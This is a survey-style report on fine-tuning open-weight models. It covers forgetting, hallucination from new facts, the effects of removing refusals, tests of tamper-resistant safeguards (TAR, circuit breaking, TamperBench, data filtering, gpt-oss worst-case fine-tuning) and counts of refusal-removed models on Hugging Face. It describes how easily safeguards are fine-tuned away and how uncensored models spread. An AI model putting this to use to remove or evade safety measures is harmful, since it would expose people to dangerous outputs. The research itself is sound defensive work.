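Suppose a question has two correct answers, A and B. The original model gives A with probability 0.6, B with 0.1 and a wrong answer with 0.3. Two fine-tuned models both cut wrong answers to 0.01. One gives A with probability 0.85 and B with 0.14, for a divergence of about 0.78. The other gives A with probability 0.14 and B with 0.85, for a divergence of about 1.68. They are equally accurate on this question, but the second has moved much further from the original and would probably forget more.

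In the language-model experiments, this divergence accounted for about 71% of the variation in forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues also ran a small experiment on images of digits, where they could calculate which correct labels were closest to the original model's predictions. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so the choice of training answers apparently matters more than the algorithm. Chen and colleagues similarly found that supervised training caused much less forgetting when the model generated new answers before each pass through the data, though generating them only once at the start was not enough.

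*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), however, found that reinforcement learning taught a small Qwen model the new task more slowly, and that the divergence in outputs did not fully predict what the model forgot.

Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) pose a more serious challenge in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*. They repeated several of these comparisons with lower learning rates and smaller batches (the examples processed in each step). With these settings, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 1.03 percentage points lower on the tool-use task than with the harsher settings, a difference of one question out of 97, but kept 9.27 points more of its older skills. They also repeated the case in which Chen and colleagues had found that supervised training caused the most forgetting. This time, supervised training matched reinforcement learning's gain with essentially no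 forgetting.

Chen and colleagues had also tried a lower learning rate, but reported that it fell short on the new task even with more passes over the data. Smaller batches may explain the difference, because they allow more steps per pass. But gentler settings did not work in every case. On questions from the American bar exam, supervised fine-tuning gained 23.3 points and lost 9.9 elsewhere. When Joshi and colleagues allowed a loss of at most 2 points, the gain shrank to 7.3. A method that trains on the model's own answers gained 26.7 points and lost 5.4. Much of the difference reported in 2025 was therefore due to the settings, but training on a model's own output still seems to help with some tasks.

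Another remedy is to mix old training data with the new. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that this greatly reduces forgetting and makes high learning rates usable, and these need far fewer training steps than low ones. Users of an open-weight model rarely have its pretraining data, but a language model can generate text that approximates it.

### Training on unfamiliar facts

A company may want to teach its model new facts as well as new phrasing. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) examined whether teaching a model new facts makes it assert more falsehoods about other things (*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*).

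The researchers first tested which facts Google's PaLM 2-S could already recall. They asked it each question with ten different sets of worked examples, and each time collected its most probable answer and 16 randomly sampled ones. If all of these answers were wrong, they classed the fact as unknown. They then fine-tuned the model on training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested each resulting model on questions that weren't in any of the training data.

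The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Accuracy on the test questions usually peaked within 5 to 10 passes, when the model had learned most of the known facts and few of the unknown ones, and up to then the unknown facts did almost no harm. By 50 passes it had learned everything, and its accuracy on the test had fallen. A simple equation fits the results well:

accuracy in % ≈ 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u

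Here k and u are the known and unknown facts the model has learned, each as a share of the whole training set. If half the facts are known and half unknown, the model should score about 40.6% after learning only the known half, and 36.4% after learning both halves.

The worst case was a model trained only on unknown facts. On questions the original model had reliably answered correctly, it scored 95.6% when training stopped early and 55.8% after 50 passes through the training data. Stopping early or removing the unknown facts prevented most of this damage, but the model then learned hardly any of them.

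In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) controlled the model's knowledge more tightly by inventing people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a subject of study. They taught a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model some of these biographies in extra pretraining, then fine-tuned it on a mix of familiar and new ones. When every fact of one kind was new (every university, for example), accuracy on familiar facts of that kind fell by more than half. Accuracy on questions about real people and places also dropped.

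Even a small number of new facts did considerable damage if the training set contained no familiar facts of the same kind. A shop that fine-tunes a model on a catalogue of entirely new products comes close to this worst case. Dang and colleagues largely repaired the damage by adding a few familiar facts late in training. They also ran their main experiments on models of up to 32 billion parameters.

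Researchers agree less about the cause. Dang and colleagues found that the fine-tuned model paid less attention to the name in a question, and that errors spread mainly to questions with similar wording. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) instead attributes the errors to interference between facts whose representations overlap in meaning. Its remedy is to keep the model's outputs during training close to those of an earlier version of the model. The paper also suggests freezing part of the network if the task needs no new facts.

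### Overfitting in image models

Fine-tuning an image model on a few photographs carries a high risk of overfitting, which means learning the particular examples instead of what they have in common. With four photographs of a dog and 800 training steps at one photograph per step, the model trains on each photograph 200 times. After it has learned what the dog looks like, it can reduce the loss further only by memorising details such as a sofa, a lamp and the angle of the dog's head. Requests for the dog on a beach may then produce the sofa as well, and the dog's poses begin to look alike.

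The meaning of "dog" drifts for a different reason. The caption "a [V] dog" contains the ordinary word, so each update also changes how the network responds to "dog" in any prompt. This doesn't raise the loss, because no training picture shows another dog.

Prior preservation, the DreamBooth remedy described earlier, counters both problems. The added pictures of other dogs have little effect at first, because the model itself generated them. If "a dog" begins to mean the user's pet, the error on these pictures grows, and training pushes the meaning back toward dogs in general. Their variety also counters the narrowing of poses. Mixing old text into a language model's training data applies the same idea.

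The usual quality scores can miss these problems or even reward them:

- Likeness scores are highest for a model that copies the user's photographs exactly, so the slight fall that Ruiz and colleagues saw with prior preservation may partly reflect less copying.
- Prompt scores expose some of the copying, because a sofa doesn't match "on a beach". They say little about whether the dog is the right one.
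- Variety scores measure how much pictures made from the same prompt differ from one another. Bad pictures can differ too, so these scores need to be read together with the others.
- The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares a whole collection of generated pictures with a collection of real ones. A network turns every picture into a list of numbers, and the score compares the averages μ and covariances Σ of the two collections:

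FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

A lower FID is better. Because FID summarises the whole collection of images, it may barely change if one subject in a hundred gets much worse. That would explain why Laria and colleagues found heavy damage to a single category while the overall quality measures stayed almost the same. FID can also get worse when fine-tuning succeeds, since a model that has learned to draw cartoons will produce images less like a collection of photographs.

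### Refusals and capability

Some people claim that removing refusals makes a model less capable, while others claim that it restores capability that safety training had taken away. *Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models* (Halloran, 2026) compares six open-weight models of 4 to 14 billion parameters, three of them reasoning models, before and after their safety training was undone by two methods. One method retrained the model on data that included harmful examples, and the other edited the weights directly. Both greatly reduced refusals overall, and each had the larger effect on three of the six models.

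| Average change | Retraining | Direct edit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scores on seven general tests | −13.4% | −2.2% |
| False answers to questions that invite common misconceptions | +8.9 points | +3.6 points |
| Summaries that contradict their source | +41.2 points | −1.7 points |

The retrained models did lose capability, but the lack of refusals can't explain the losses alone, because the edited models also lacked many refusals and lost much less. In Llama-3.1-8B, the score for following instructions fell from 79.9% to 30.9% after retraining, while the edited version scored 80.3%. Forgetting is a more likely cause. A control model trained in the same way on only harmless examples would show how much of the loss came from the training itself.

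The direct edit also reduced capability, mainly in the reasoning models. They lost about 4% on average, compared with 0.3% for the other three models.

The second claim, that refusals hold back general ability, has less support. If it were true, the edited models should have scored higher, but no model's average score improved after either change. Perplexity's general benchmarks for R1 1776 also showed almost no change.

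These results don't show how safety training affected the model's abilities in the first place. It may have reduced some of them in ways that removing refusals doesn't reverse. To find out, a developer would have to compare two copies of a model post-trained identically, except that one got no safety examples. When Qi and colleagues added safety examples in 2024, general quality fell slightly, which suggests that the loss from safety training can be small but isn't always zero.

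Part of the appeal of the second claim may come from confusing willingness with correctness. When a test counts a refusal as a wrong answer,

score = share of questions answered × share of those answers that are correct

In a hypothetical example, a model answers 70% of a set of medical questions and gets 80% of those right, for a score of 56%. After modification it answers 98% and gets 65% of those right, so its score rises to 63.7%. But its wrong answers also rise, from 14% of all questions to 34.3%, and a user who relies on any one answer is more likely to be misled. A report on a modified model should therefore give the percentages of correct, wrong and declined answers for each test.

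### What to measure before and after

Someone who fine-tunes a model needs at least these measurements for both the original and the new version:

| Measurement | A suitable test |
| --- | --- |
| Target task | examples kept out of the training data |
| Unrelated tasks | some multiple-choice questions and some that require written answers |
| Factual accuracy | questions that the original model answered correctly, including some close to any new facts |
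| Refusal of unsafe requests | a fixed set of unsafe prompts |
| Refusal of safe requests | safe prompts that look dangerous, such as those in XSTest |

Tests on tasks unrelated to the fine-tuning need both multiple-choice questions and questions that require a written answer. Joshi and colleagues found that most of the damage appeared when the model had to write an answer, in tests of code, mathematics, instruction-following and safety. Multiple-choice scores stayed comparatively stable, so a user who checked only those could miss most of the loss.

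Only a few tests are needed. Joshi and colleagues used nine groups of tests, but a set of three (general knowledge, mathematics and refusal of harmful prompts) led them to the same settings on two further tasks. Their suite doesn't test for over-refusal, so safe prompts have to be added to measure it.

Training metrics are a poor substitute for testing the model's earlier abilities. Joshi and colleagues found that neither the loss on the new task nor the distance the weights had moved gave useful warning of severe forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues propose KL divergence, which may predict forgetting better and needs no old test data, but the 2026 work on its limits suggests using it only as an early sign.

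The user should also use these measurements to choose which version to keep. Joshi and colleagues recommend adding the change in the average score on older skills to the gain on the new task and keeping the version with the highest total. On science questions, choosing by the new task alone gained another 2.2 points but lowered the average on older skills by a further 7.1 points. Weighting the two equally is only a starting point, and the average can hide a large fall in one skill. A user who can't accept any loss of refusals should set a separate limit for them and discard every version that exceeds it.

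## Tests of safeguards meant to survive fine-tuning

Developers cannot control how other people train a model once its weights are published, so researchers have tried to build in safeguards that survive further training. Nobody has yet built a permanent one, so researchers measure how much data, computing time and skill it takes to remove a safeguard. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) say that practical defences can at best make harmful fine-tuning "sufficiently onerous".

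The three main approaches developers have tried are training a model to keep its refusals under simulated tampering, disrupting how it processes harmful material, and keeping that material out of its training data.

### Training against simulated tampering

Ordinary safety training optimizes only a model's current behaviour. It therefore treats two models that each refuse 99% of harmful requests as equally good, even if a short round of fine-tuning would leave one refusing 70% and the other 20%.

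TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance, makes that difference part of the training. The developer copies the model, fine-tunes the copy as an attacker might, and measures how much harmful behaviour has come back. Training then adjusts the original weights so that the next simulated attack achieves less. In outline, it looks for weights θ that minimise

L_keep(θ) + λ × average over simulated attacks a of L_safe(a(θ))

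Here a(θ) denotes the weights after attack a. L_safe is higher when the safeguard performs worse after the attack, L_keep measures loss of ordinary ability, and λ sets the balance between the two. This is a form of meta-learning, in which one training process runs inside another.

TAR takes a lot of compute because of the nesting, since every adjustment requires some simulated fine-tuning first. O'Brien and colleagues left it out of their experiments for that reason and because they considered it delicate. The developer also has to choose which attacks to simulate. Casper and colleagues point out that developers have trained each method of this kind against a narrow class of tampering, so the resistance may not carry over to other kinds.

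### Disrupting the internal processing

Circuit breaking works on the model's internal activity. As text passes through a network, each layer represents it as a long list of numbers. Circuit breaking trains LoRA adapters at several layers so that these lists stay the same for harmless text and change completely for harmful text. In simplified form, with h for the list at one layer, the loss is

‖h_new − h_old‖² on harmless text + max(0, cos(h_new, h_old)) on harmful text

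The cosine is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Once it reaches 0, the later layers no longer receive the signal they had learned to use, and a harmful answer tends to become incoherent. This can happen anywhere in a reply, whereas ordinary safety training mostly affects the opening words.

Since the adapters leave the original weights unchanged, the knowledge may still be there, and further training could recover it. In O'Brien and colleagues' tests, circuit breaking worked well before fine-tuning but soon became ineffective once the model was fine-tuned, even on harmless text unrelated to the forbidden subject.

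### TamperBench

The inventors of each defence tested it on different data, with different measures and against attacks of different strength. In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) put 21 open-weight models through the same nine kinds of tampering. Sixteen were ordinary releases, and the other five were defended versions of Meta's 8-billion-parameter model Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which came from the defences' inventors.

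An automatic judge scored each reply to a harmful request from 0 to 1. A refusal scored 0, and a reply that complied scored higher the more specific and convincing it was. The judge didn't check whether the advice would work.

For each model, Hossain and colleagues looked for the highest harmfulness score that tampering could produce without lowering the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of knowledge and reasoning, by more than 10%. The limit is relative, so a model that starts at 45% may fall to 40.5%. They set it because a badly damaged model can still get a high harmfulness score. When they maximised harmfulness alone, one model answered harmful requests, but its MMLU-Pro score fell from 59% to 18%, so it would have been little help with anything.

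Every model exceeded 0.74 in its worst case, and the undefended models of 7 to 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. These are the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct with and without two of the defences:

| Version | MMLU-Pro before tampering | Worst-case harmfulness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Undefended | 0.45 | 0.88 |
| CRL, an extension of circuit breaking | about 0.45 | 0.87 |
| TAR | about 0.18 | 0.76 |

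TAR lowered the worst case by 0.12, but it also cut the model's MMLU-Pro score by more than half before any tampering. About 8 of the 27 percentage points lost came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers. Some of TAR's apparent safety may also come from this loss of capability, since a less capable model writes less convincing harmful replies. The original circuit-breaking model, also among the five, didn't do noticeably better than the undefended version.

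Published models might be poor examples of their methods, so Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves to three models of about 8 billion parameters. No defence withstood all the tests while keeping the model's abilities. TAR reduced average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

The defences did better against much weaker tampering, which used little training and a small share of harmful data. Once tuned, a defence called Booster cut one model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07, and a version of TAR cut another's from 0.39 to 0.22. That might help against accidental damage, but with the same tuned defences, every model scored 0.82 or above under the stronger test.

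Most of this evidence concerns models of up to 8 billion parameters. Hossain and colleagues ran a few preliminary tests at 32 and 70 billion, and both models were about as easy to tamper with as smaller models in the same families. They did not test training-data filtering, and their score would be a poor measure of it because a filtered model might comply with a harmful request but give a confident, wrong answer.

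### Claimed and independently found resistance

Casper and colleagues report that developers often claim their defences resist thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. When other researchers test such defences, the best hold for only several hundred training steps.

Part of this gap may come from the use of different units. At 16 examples per step, 300 steps use 4,800 examples, which would fall within the range that inventors claim. Hossain and colleagues cite this comparison with both figures in steps, which makes the gap look larger than the original wording does. Casper and colleagues themselves list the mixture of measures (tokens, steps, computing time, effort) as a reason results in this field are hard to compare.

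But units can't explain everything, because TamperBench used the same tests throughout and its defended models still did badly. A more ordinary explanation is that inventors test a defence against some reasonable attacks and publish when it passes, while outsiders keep changing the attack settings until something works, as a real attacker would. Casper and colleagues note that results can depend heavily on those settings, and that a safeguard which survives one kind of tampering can fail against another.

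(Casper is also an author of TamperBench and of the filtering study described next, so these sources are less independent of one another than they may appear.)

### Leaving the knowledge out

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., August 2025), from the research group EleutherAI and the British government's AI Security Institute, is the most thorough test of training-data filtering so far.

Researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. The first 500 billion came from general web text, and the last 50 billion contained more instructive and specialised material. The models differed in how much text about potentially dangerous biology the researchers had removed.

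The filter has two stages:

1. A program searches each document for technical terms from a prepared list. Documents with fewer than two of them go straight into the training data. About 92% of the pretraining documents passed this way, at almost no cost.
2. A small language model reads the remaining documents and judges them by their meaning, so that a harmless article doesn't disappear because of its vocabulary.

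The whole process took a day and a half on 80 data-centre chips and used less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model.

One of the two filtered models in the main comparison used only the word list, which removed 8.4% of its pretraining documents and 9.4% of the documents in the final phase. The other used the same word list for pretraining and added the more precise second stage only for the final phase, the last eleventh of training, where filtering removed 5.0% of the documents. O'Brien and colleagues preferred to remove too much rather than too little, and repeated some of the remaining documents for the filtered models so that all models trained for equally long.

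O'Brien and colleagues measured what the models knew with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test whose questions are related to biological threats but harmless in themselves. Always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46% on this test, when guessing should give 25%. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and made a second version that doesn't show the options side by side.

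On the second version, the filtered models did no better than chance. On the multiple-choice version, they scored lower than the unfiltered model but higher than models with circuit breaking. Tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension showed no loss of skills outside biology. O'Brien and colleagues add that removing so much text might have effects that standard tests don't detect.

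The researchers then fine-tuned the models on the missing subject for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as the models with safeguards added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on unrelated harmless text left the filtered models' biology scores unchanged.

O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 steps of fine-tuning doesn't take much computing, and that anyone able to run 100 steps can probably run thousands. Their longest runs took about 17 hours on two chips. They think the real obstacle may be getting good training text, since the test they used and its accompanying documents cost over $200,000 to produce, and truly dangerous material would require rarer expertise. Casper and colleagues are less sure how much of a barrier the data would be, and nobody has measured it.

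O'Brien and colleagues built the filter they tested, so their result counts as a claimed figure until outsiders repeat it. They have published the models so that others can try. The models were also weak for their size, and training stopped once the unfiltered version could answer about half of the biology questions. A larger model might learn more from whatever gets through a filter, which Casper and colleagues list as an open problem.

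### When the prompt supplies what is missing

Filtered models can still use information given in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions, each answerable from the summary of a scientific paper, and asked them with and without the summary in the prompt. The filtered models did well when the summary was included.

Circuit breaking helped here because it disrupts the processing of the subject wherever the information comes from. Models with both safeguards resisted answering even when given the text, and did better in several other tests than models with either one alone. But no combination of safeguards withstood fine-tuning when the researchers also supplied the text.

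This weakness is more serious the more a model adds to a document that its user already has. O'Brien and colleagues argue that it may add little, because someone who can give a model a search tool can also use the tool themselves. Casper and colleagues raise the counterargument that human experts search their own field better than novices do. If language models are similar, a filtered model with a search tool would be more useful than a novice but less useful than a model that knows the subject. They know of no direct test of this in large models.

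The same weakness could be an advantage when a developer hosts its own model. The developer could train one filtered model and let only trusted users connect it to a specialist library.

### Training against a subject during pretraining

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether training filtered models on false information would make them harder to retrain than filtering alone. They added rewritten, incorrect biology texts to the final phase of training. This slowed later relearning slightly at best, and it often raised the filtered models' test scores. They suspect that the texts taught the models enough of the subject's vocabulary to guess better.

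In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) found a defence that worked better, at least in small models. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and removed the most medical fifth of their training data. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they trained the model for one step on some of the removed documents with the sign of the loss reversed, which made those documents less probable. This tests Casper and colleagues' suggestion that defences might last longer if developers applied them during pretraining.

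To measure resistance, Glarou and Jaggi counted how many tokens of medical text it took to bring each model to the level of an unfiltered one in predicting such text:

| Parameters | Tokens needed after filtering alone | Tokens needed after filtering and suppression | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 113 million | 0.13 million | 0.39 million | 3.1 |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.47 million | 4.1 |
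| 521 million | 0.12 million | 1.58 million | 13.5 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 million | 2.09 million | 20.4 |

The advantage grew with model size. In the largest model, suppression hardly affected the prediction of general text, though it worsened prediction in biology, the subject closest to medicine, slightly more than filtering alone did. A common method of removing knowledge after pretraining never needed more than about one and a half times as many tokens as filtering.

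Two million tokens is only roughly 1.5 million words, perhaps fifteen books, and 0.01% of the largest model's pretraining data. When filtering was the only safeguard, fine-tuning on the equivalent of a single novel was enough to undo it.

This result doesn't necessarily contradict *Deep Ignorance*, where filtered models resisted 300 million tokens of fine-tuning, because the two studies measured different things. A model can quickly get better at predicting medical papers by learning how they are worded. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether the model could answer questions, which depends on facts that take longer to learn. On medical questions, Glarou and Jaggi's suppressed models stayed behind the filtered ones until the end of the longest runs. Still, their largest model is about a seventh the size of O'Brien and colleagues' models, they pretrained each version only once, and nobody knows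 whether the growth with size would continue in larger models.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make the larger model. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) objected to the usual practice of testing only whether the released model refuses harmful requests, because this doesn't show what the model could do after someone modifies it. They fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker who had technical skill and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but couldn't build such a model from scratch.

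They compared the result with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and with o3, which OpenAI offered only as a service. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below the "High" level in its risk framework. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

After this training, gpt-oss still performed below o3 overall. In biology it scored about as well as the best open-weight models or slightly better. In cybersecurity the extra training made little difference, mainly because the model managed its time and tools badly. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a little to the biological capabilities already available but wouldn't significantly advance them, which contributed to the decision to publish the model.

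A developer is in some ways the best party to run such a test. OpenAI used its own most effective training methods, which few outsiders have. But it also had an interest in releasing the model, and it chose the tests, the imagined attacker and the threshold. It kept the fine-tuned versions private. There are good reasons for this, but it prevents others from checking whether a better attempt would have gone further. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, worked with OpenAI on four further tests, in which the fine-tuned model performed on average about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's model with web access.

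Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was small, their tools were simple, and an attacker might gain more by putting back the biology data that OpenAI had filtered out. They also didn't fine-tune the rival models, which probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was.

They also raise a larger problem with comparisons of this kind. If every developer asks only whether its model is much worse than what is already public, ten releases that each add two points will add twenty in total, without any one of them looking like a significant step. They therefore recommend considering absolute risk as well.

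The study also tested whether filtering the pretraining data for gpt-oss had made a difference. OpenAI had removed some hazardous material and roughly halved several biology collections. The researchers compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, which has similar general abilities but didn't undergo the same reduction, and found no substantial difference in biology. This doesn't refute *Deep Ignorance*, whose filters tried to remove nearly everything on their subject, because gpt-oss was still trained on a lot of biology. It does suggest that a developer's statement that it "filtered" its data means little without the amount removed and a test of the knowledge left in the model.

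Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported a test of deliberate harmful fine-tuning before release.

### Immunised image models

Fine-tuning can reverse concept erasure even when the training images are harmless. In immunisation, the developer changes the model's weights in advance so that later training on a chosen subject works poorly.

Abdalla, Shaheen and colleagues (2025), in *GIFT*, do this by alternating between two kinds of training step. One is ordinary training on safe pictures, to preserve quality. The other changes only the layers that connect the words of the prompt to the picture, and it minimises

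−(error on pictures of the unwanted subject) + β × (distance between the model's internal activity and random noise)

The minus sign trains the model to draw the unwanted subject badly. That alone isn't enough, because the model's inner layers can still represent the subject, which makes it easier to relearn in later training. The second term scrambles those representations, much as circuit breaking does in a language model, and β sets the term's weight.

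Abdalla and colleagues tested their method, GIFT, on Stable Diffusion 1.5, using harmless objects such as a toy tortoise and the styles of ten artists. They compared it with IMMA, an earlier immunisation method, and ESD, the erasure method from 2023. When they fine-tuned each model on pictures in van Gogh's style, the ESD model relearned the style within about 100 steps. The IMMA model kept producing noise, but it had also become much worse at drawing unrelated things. The GIFT model resisted learning the style for about 600 steps. Its pictures then began to resemble the training examples, but it still couldn't apply the style to a new subject, such as a cat.

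The trade-off is similar to TAR's, since the method that resisted most also did the most damage. GIFT deliberately takes a middle position, because Abdalla and colleagues see some ability to relearn as an advantage when people also fine-tune models for good reasons. The developer has to decide in advance which subjects to protect against, and needs pictures of each. Six hundred steps is also fewer than a typical hobbyist may use to fine-tune a model on a dog, so the protection delays relearning but doesn't prevent it.

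Filtering the training images has given no better protection. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* that current filtering methods offered limited protection to hosted models and none to open-weight ones.

### Why filtering did better for biology text

O'Brien and colleagues suggest part of an answer by distinguishing knowledge from propensities, such as a tendency to write insults or go along with harmful requests. Technical knowledge consists of precise facts that appear in a small share of documents, and a model that has never read them can't easily work them out. For example, a model that knows plenty of history still can't deduce the date of an obscure treaty. Rudeness requires no rare facts, so a model can pick it up from almost anywhere. This would explain why, in the studies they discuss,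 filtering out toxic text didn't reliably make models safer and sometimes made them easier to manipulate.

Pictures seem closer to the second case, because an image model can assemble a scene from familiar parts, as Friedrich and colleagues' filtered model apparently did.

Success is also judged differently for text and pictures. An answer about a laboratory method is useless if one important detail is wrong, but a picture can contain many errors and still be recognisable. The text experiments measured correct answers, so a model that had relearned half of the subject would still have scored fairly low. By the standards for pictures, that much relearning might have counted as a success for the attacker.

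How well filtering lasts probably depends more on what is removed than on whether the model handles text or images. Casper and colleagues read the evidence as showing that filtering lasts when it removes a whole scientific or technical field, but works poorly for narrower scientific topics, toxicity and refusals. They leave open how well it would work for skills with both harmful and protective uses, such as finding weaknesses in software. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) examines filtering in models of protein sequences, which are neither ordinary text nor images.

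Someone could help settle the matter by filtering pictures in which details count, such as wiring diagrams, out of an image model's training data and then testing whether the circuits it draws would work. If the model resisted relearning them for as long as the biology models did, precision would be the likely explanation. If it relearned them as quickly as van Gogh's style, something about pictures, or about how image models learn them, would have to make filtering less effective.

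## What surveys of public model repositories show

To find out how often people fine-tune open models, researchers count the models that people publish. They mostly look at Hugging Face, which hosts more than two million models of every kind, and Civitai, which specialises in image generation. Each upload gets its own page, called a repository, with the files and a description. Most surveys count these pages, so a model that three people have uploaded counts three times.

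### Fine-tuned models among all downloads

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) draws on Hugging Face's internal download records from June 2020 to August 2025. The study covers the 200 most downloaded models of each week, a total of 2,875 different models that account for about half of all downloads. Trained annotators read each model's documentation and recorded whether its makers had started from an earlier model's weights and, if so, how they had changed those weights.

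About two in five downloads in this sample went to models modified by supervised fine-tuning (21%), continued pretraining (16%) or quantisation (4%). At least 7% went to models modified more than once. These are averages over five years, but quantised models rose from 1.1% of downloads in 2023 to 12.2% in 2025. Over the same period, models made with parameter-efficient fine-tuning, the family of methods that includes LoRA, rose from 6.1% to 8.8%.

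Little of this concerns refusals or forbidden subjects. About half the downloads in the sample were of models that turn text or pictures into lists of numbers for searching or sorting, and don't generate text or images. The 21% covers a version of such a model fine-tuned to match customers' questions with help pages and, by the annotators' definition, a chat model that a developer made from its own pretrained model. The figure is good evidence that fine-tuning is a routine part of how people use open-weight models, but it doesn't measure how much of that fine-tuning changes what a model will produce or refuse.

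The sample also consists of popular models, while most personal projects are obscure. Longpre and colleagues excluded about a million of the 1.88 million models on the site, mainly for having fewer than 200 downloads, which suggested that hardly anyone but the developer had used them.

### Two counts of refusal-removed models

*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a report by the AI security company 10a Labs, covers repositories that appeared on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026. The researchers searched for 55 terms, some of them Chinese or Japanese, and listed everything from 15 producers they already knew, which gave 17,727 candidates. The language model GPT-5 sorted these and rejected 30% as false hits. The remaining 12,360 repositories were 3,471 original refusal-removed models, 8,164 compressed copies, 547 merged models and 178 data sets. Nobody checked the sorting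 by hand, and 10a Labs did not measure how often it was wrong or how many models the search had missed.

An earlier study, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), found 11,598 such models as of 1 July 2025. It started from 17,104 language models on Hugging Face and built a network showing which models had been fine-tuned, merged or compressed to make others, and with what data. A classifier then used these relationships to label models whose descriptions didn't mention safeguards. For example, if a model's maker says only that it was built from a refusal-removed model and a collection of toxic text, the new model probably doesn't refuse much either.

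The classifier was right for about 99% of 2,436 models with known labels. These were fairly clear cases, though, because the labels came from descriptions that openly mentioned either missing safeguards or safety training. Lin and colleagues also sent 55 harmful requests to each of 106 models and searched the replies for typical refusal phrases. The 84 models labelled as lacking safeguards answered without such a phrase 69% of the time, compared with 23% for the other 22. The label therefore partly predicts behaviour, but a model described as "uncensored" may still refuse quite often.

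It would be a mistake to put the two totals side by side and conclude that the number of refusal-removed models fell from 11,598 to 3,471:

| | Lin and colleagues | 10a Labs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Period | everything on the site by July 2025, going back to 2022 | January 2024 to early March 2026 |
| What counts | any language model without effective safeguards | models whose safeguards someone removed on purpose, and copies of them |
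| Compressed copies | 8,647, included in the total | 8,164, counted separately |
| Other models | 2,951 | 3,471 originals and 547 merged models |

Most of the apparent difference comes from the compressed copies, which make up three quarters of the earlier total. Definitions also matter, because Lin and colleagues include pretrained models that never learned to refuse. The most downloaded model in their collection, Mistral-7B-v0.1, is a pretrained model from Mistral AI with almost 20 million downloads. The ten most downloaded models account for nearly half of all downloads in the collection, and at least five of them are of this kind. The collection also includes R1 1776, Perplexity's retrained version of DeepSeek R1, which has the second-highest number of "likes". A download figure for "uncensored models" taken from this study would therefore mostly reflect the popularity of a few well-known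 models whose refusals nobody had removed.

The two figures for compressed copies differ by only 6%, but they aren't directly comparable because the earlier one includes copies of pretrained models and of anything uploaded before 2024. Sokhansanj (2025), which 10a Labs cites, counted 8,608 models using a third method. All three counts support the claim that Hugging Face hosts thousands of these repositories, but the differences between them don't measure growth because each used a different method.

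Growth can only be measured within a single study. Lin and colleagues found 42 new repositories in April 2023 and 872 in March 2025, including copies. In 10a Labs' data, producers published about 89 originals a month until November 2025, when a tool that automated much of the work appeared, and about 338 a month afterwards. The tool accounts for roughly 54% of the later output. That would leave about 155 a month made by other means, so production seems to have been rising even without the tool, although a fifth of the originals show no sign of how they were made.

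People mostly modify whichever open-weight models are popular at the time. Models from Chinese developers, mainly Alibaba's Qwen family, were the basis of 1% of new repositories at the beginning of 2024 and 55% in the second quarter of 2025. Since then the share has stayed between 43% and 51%. 10a Labs attributes this to Qwen's wide use and sees no deliberate preference for Chinese models. About 41% of the repositories hold models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on an ordinary gaming computer or a good laptop.

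### How copying keeps a model available

A refusal-removed model usually begins as one set of large files on one person's account. It then spreads in several steps:

1. Somebody else downloads it, compresses it by quantisation and uploads the result from their own account. Different programs need different file formats, so one original may lead to several compressed versions.
2. Other people copy these versions to other hosting sites and to registries of ready-to-run models.
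3. Developers write applications that fetch the model from a registry. Their users may never visit the page of the person who made it.

Each copy is a complete model that works without the original, so it remains available if the first account or the host deletes the original files. Files that people have downloaded to their computers also remain, and anyone who has them can upload them again.

Compression rarely undoes the modification. Lin and colleagues found that compressed models answered 68% of harmful requests without refusing, compared with 72% for the models they were made from. One exception is R1 1776, whose 8-bit copy went back to refusing some political questions.

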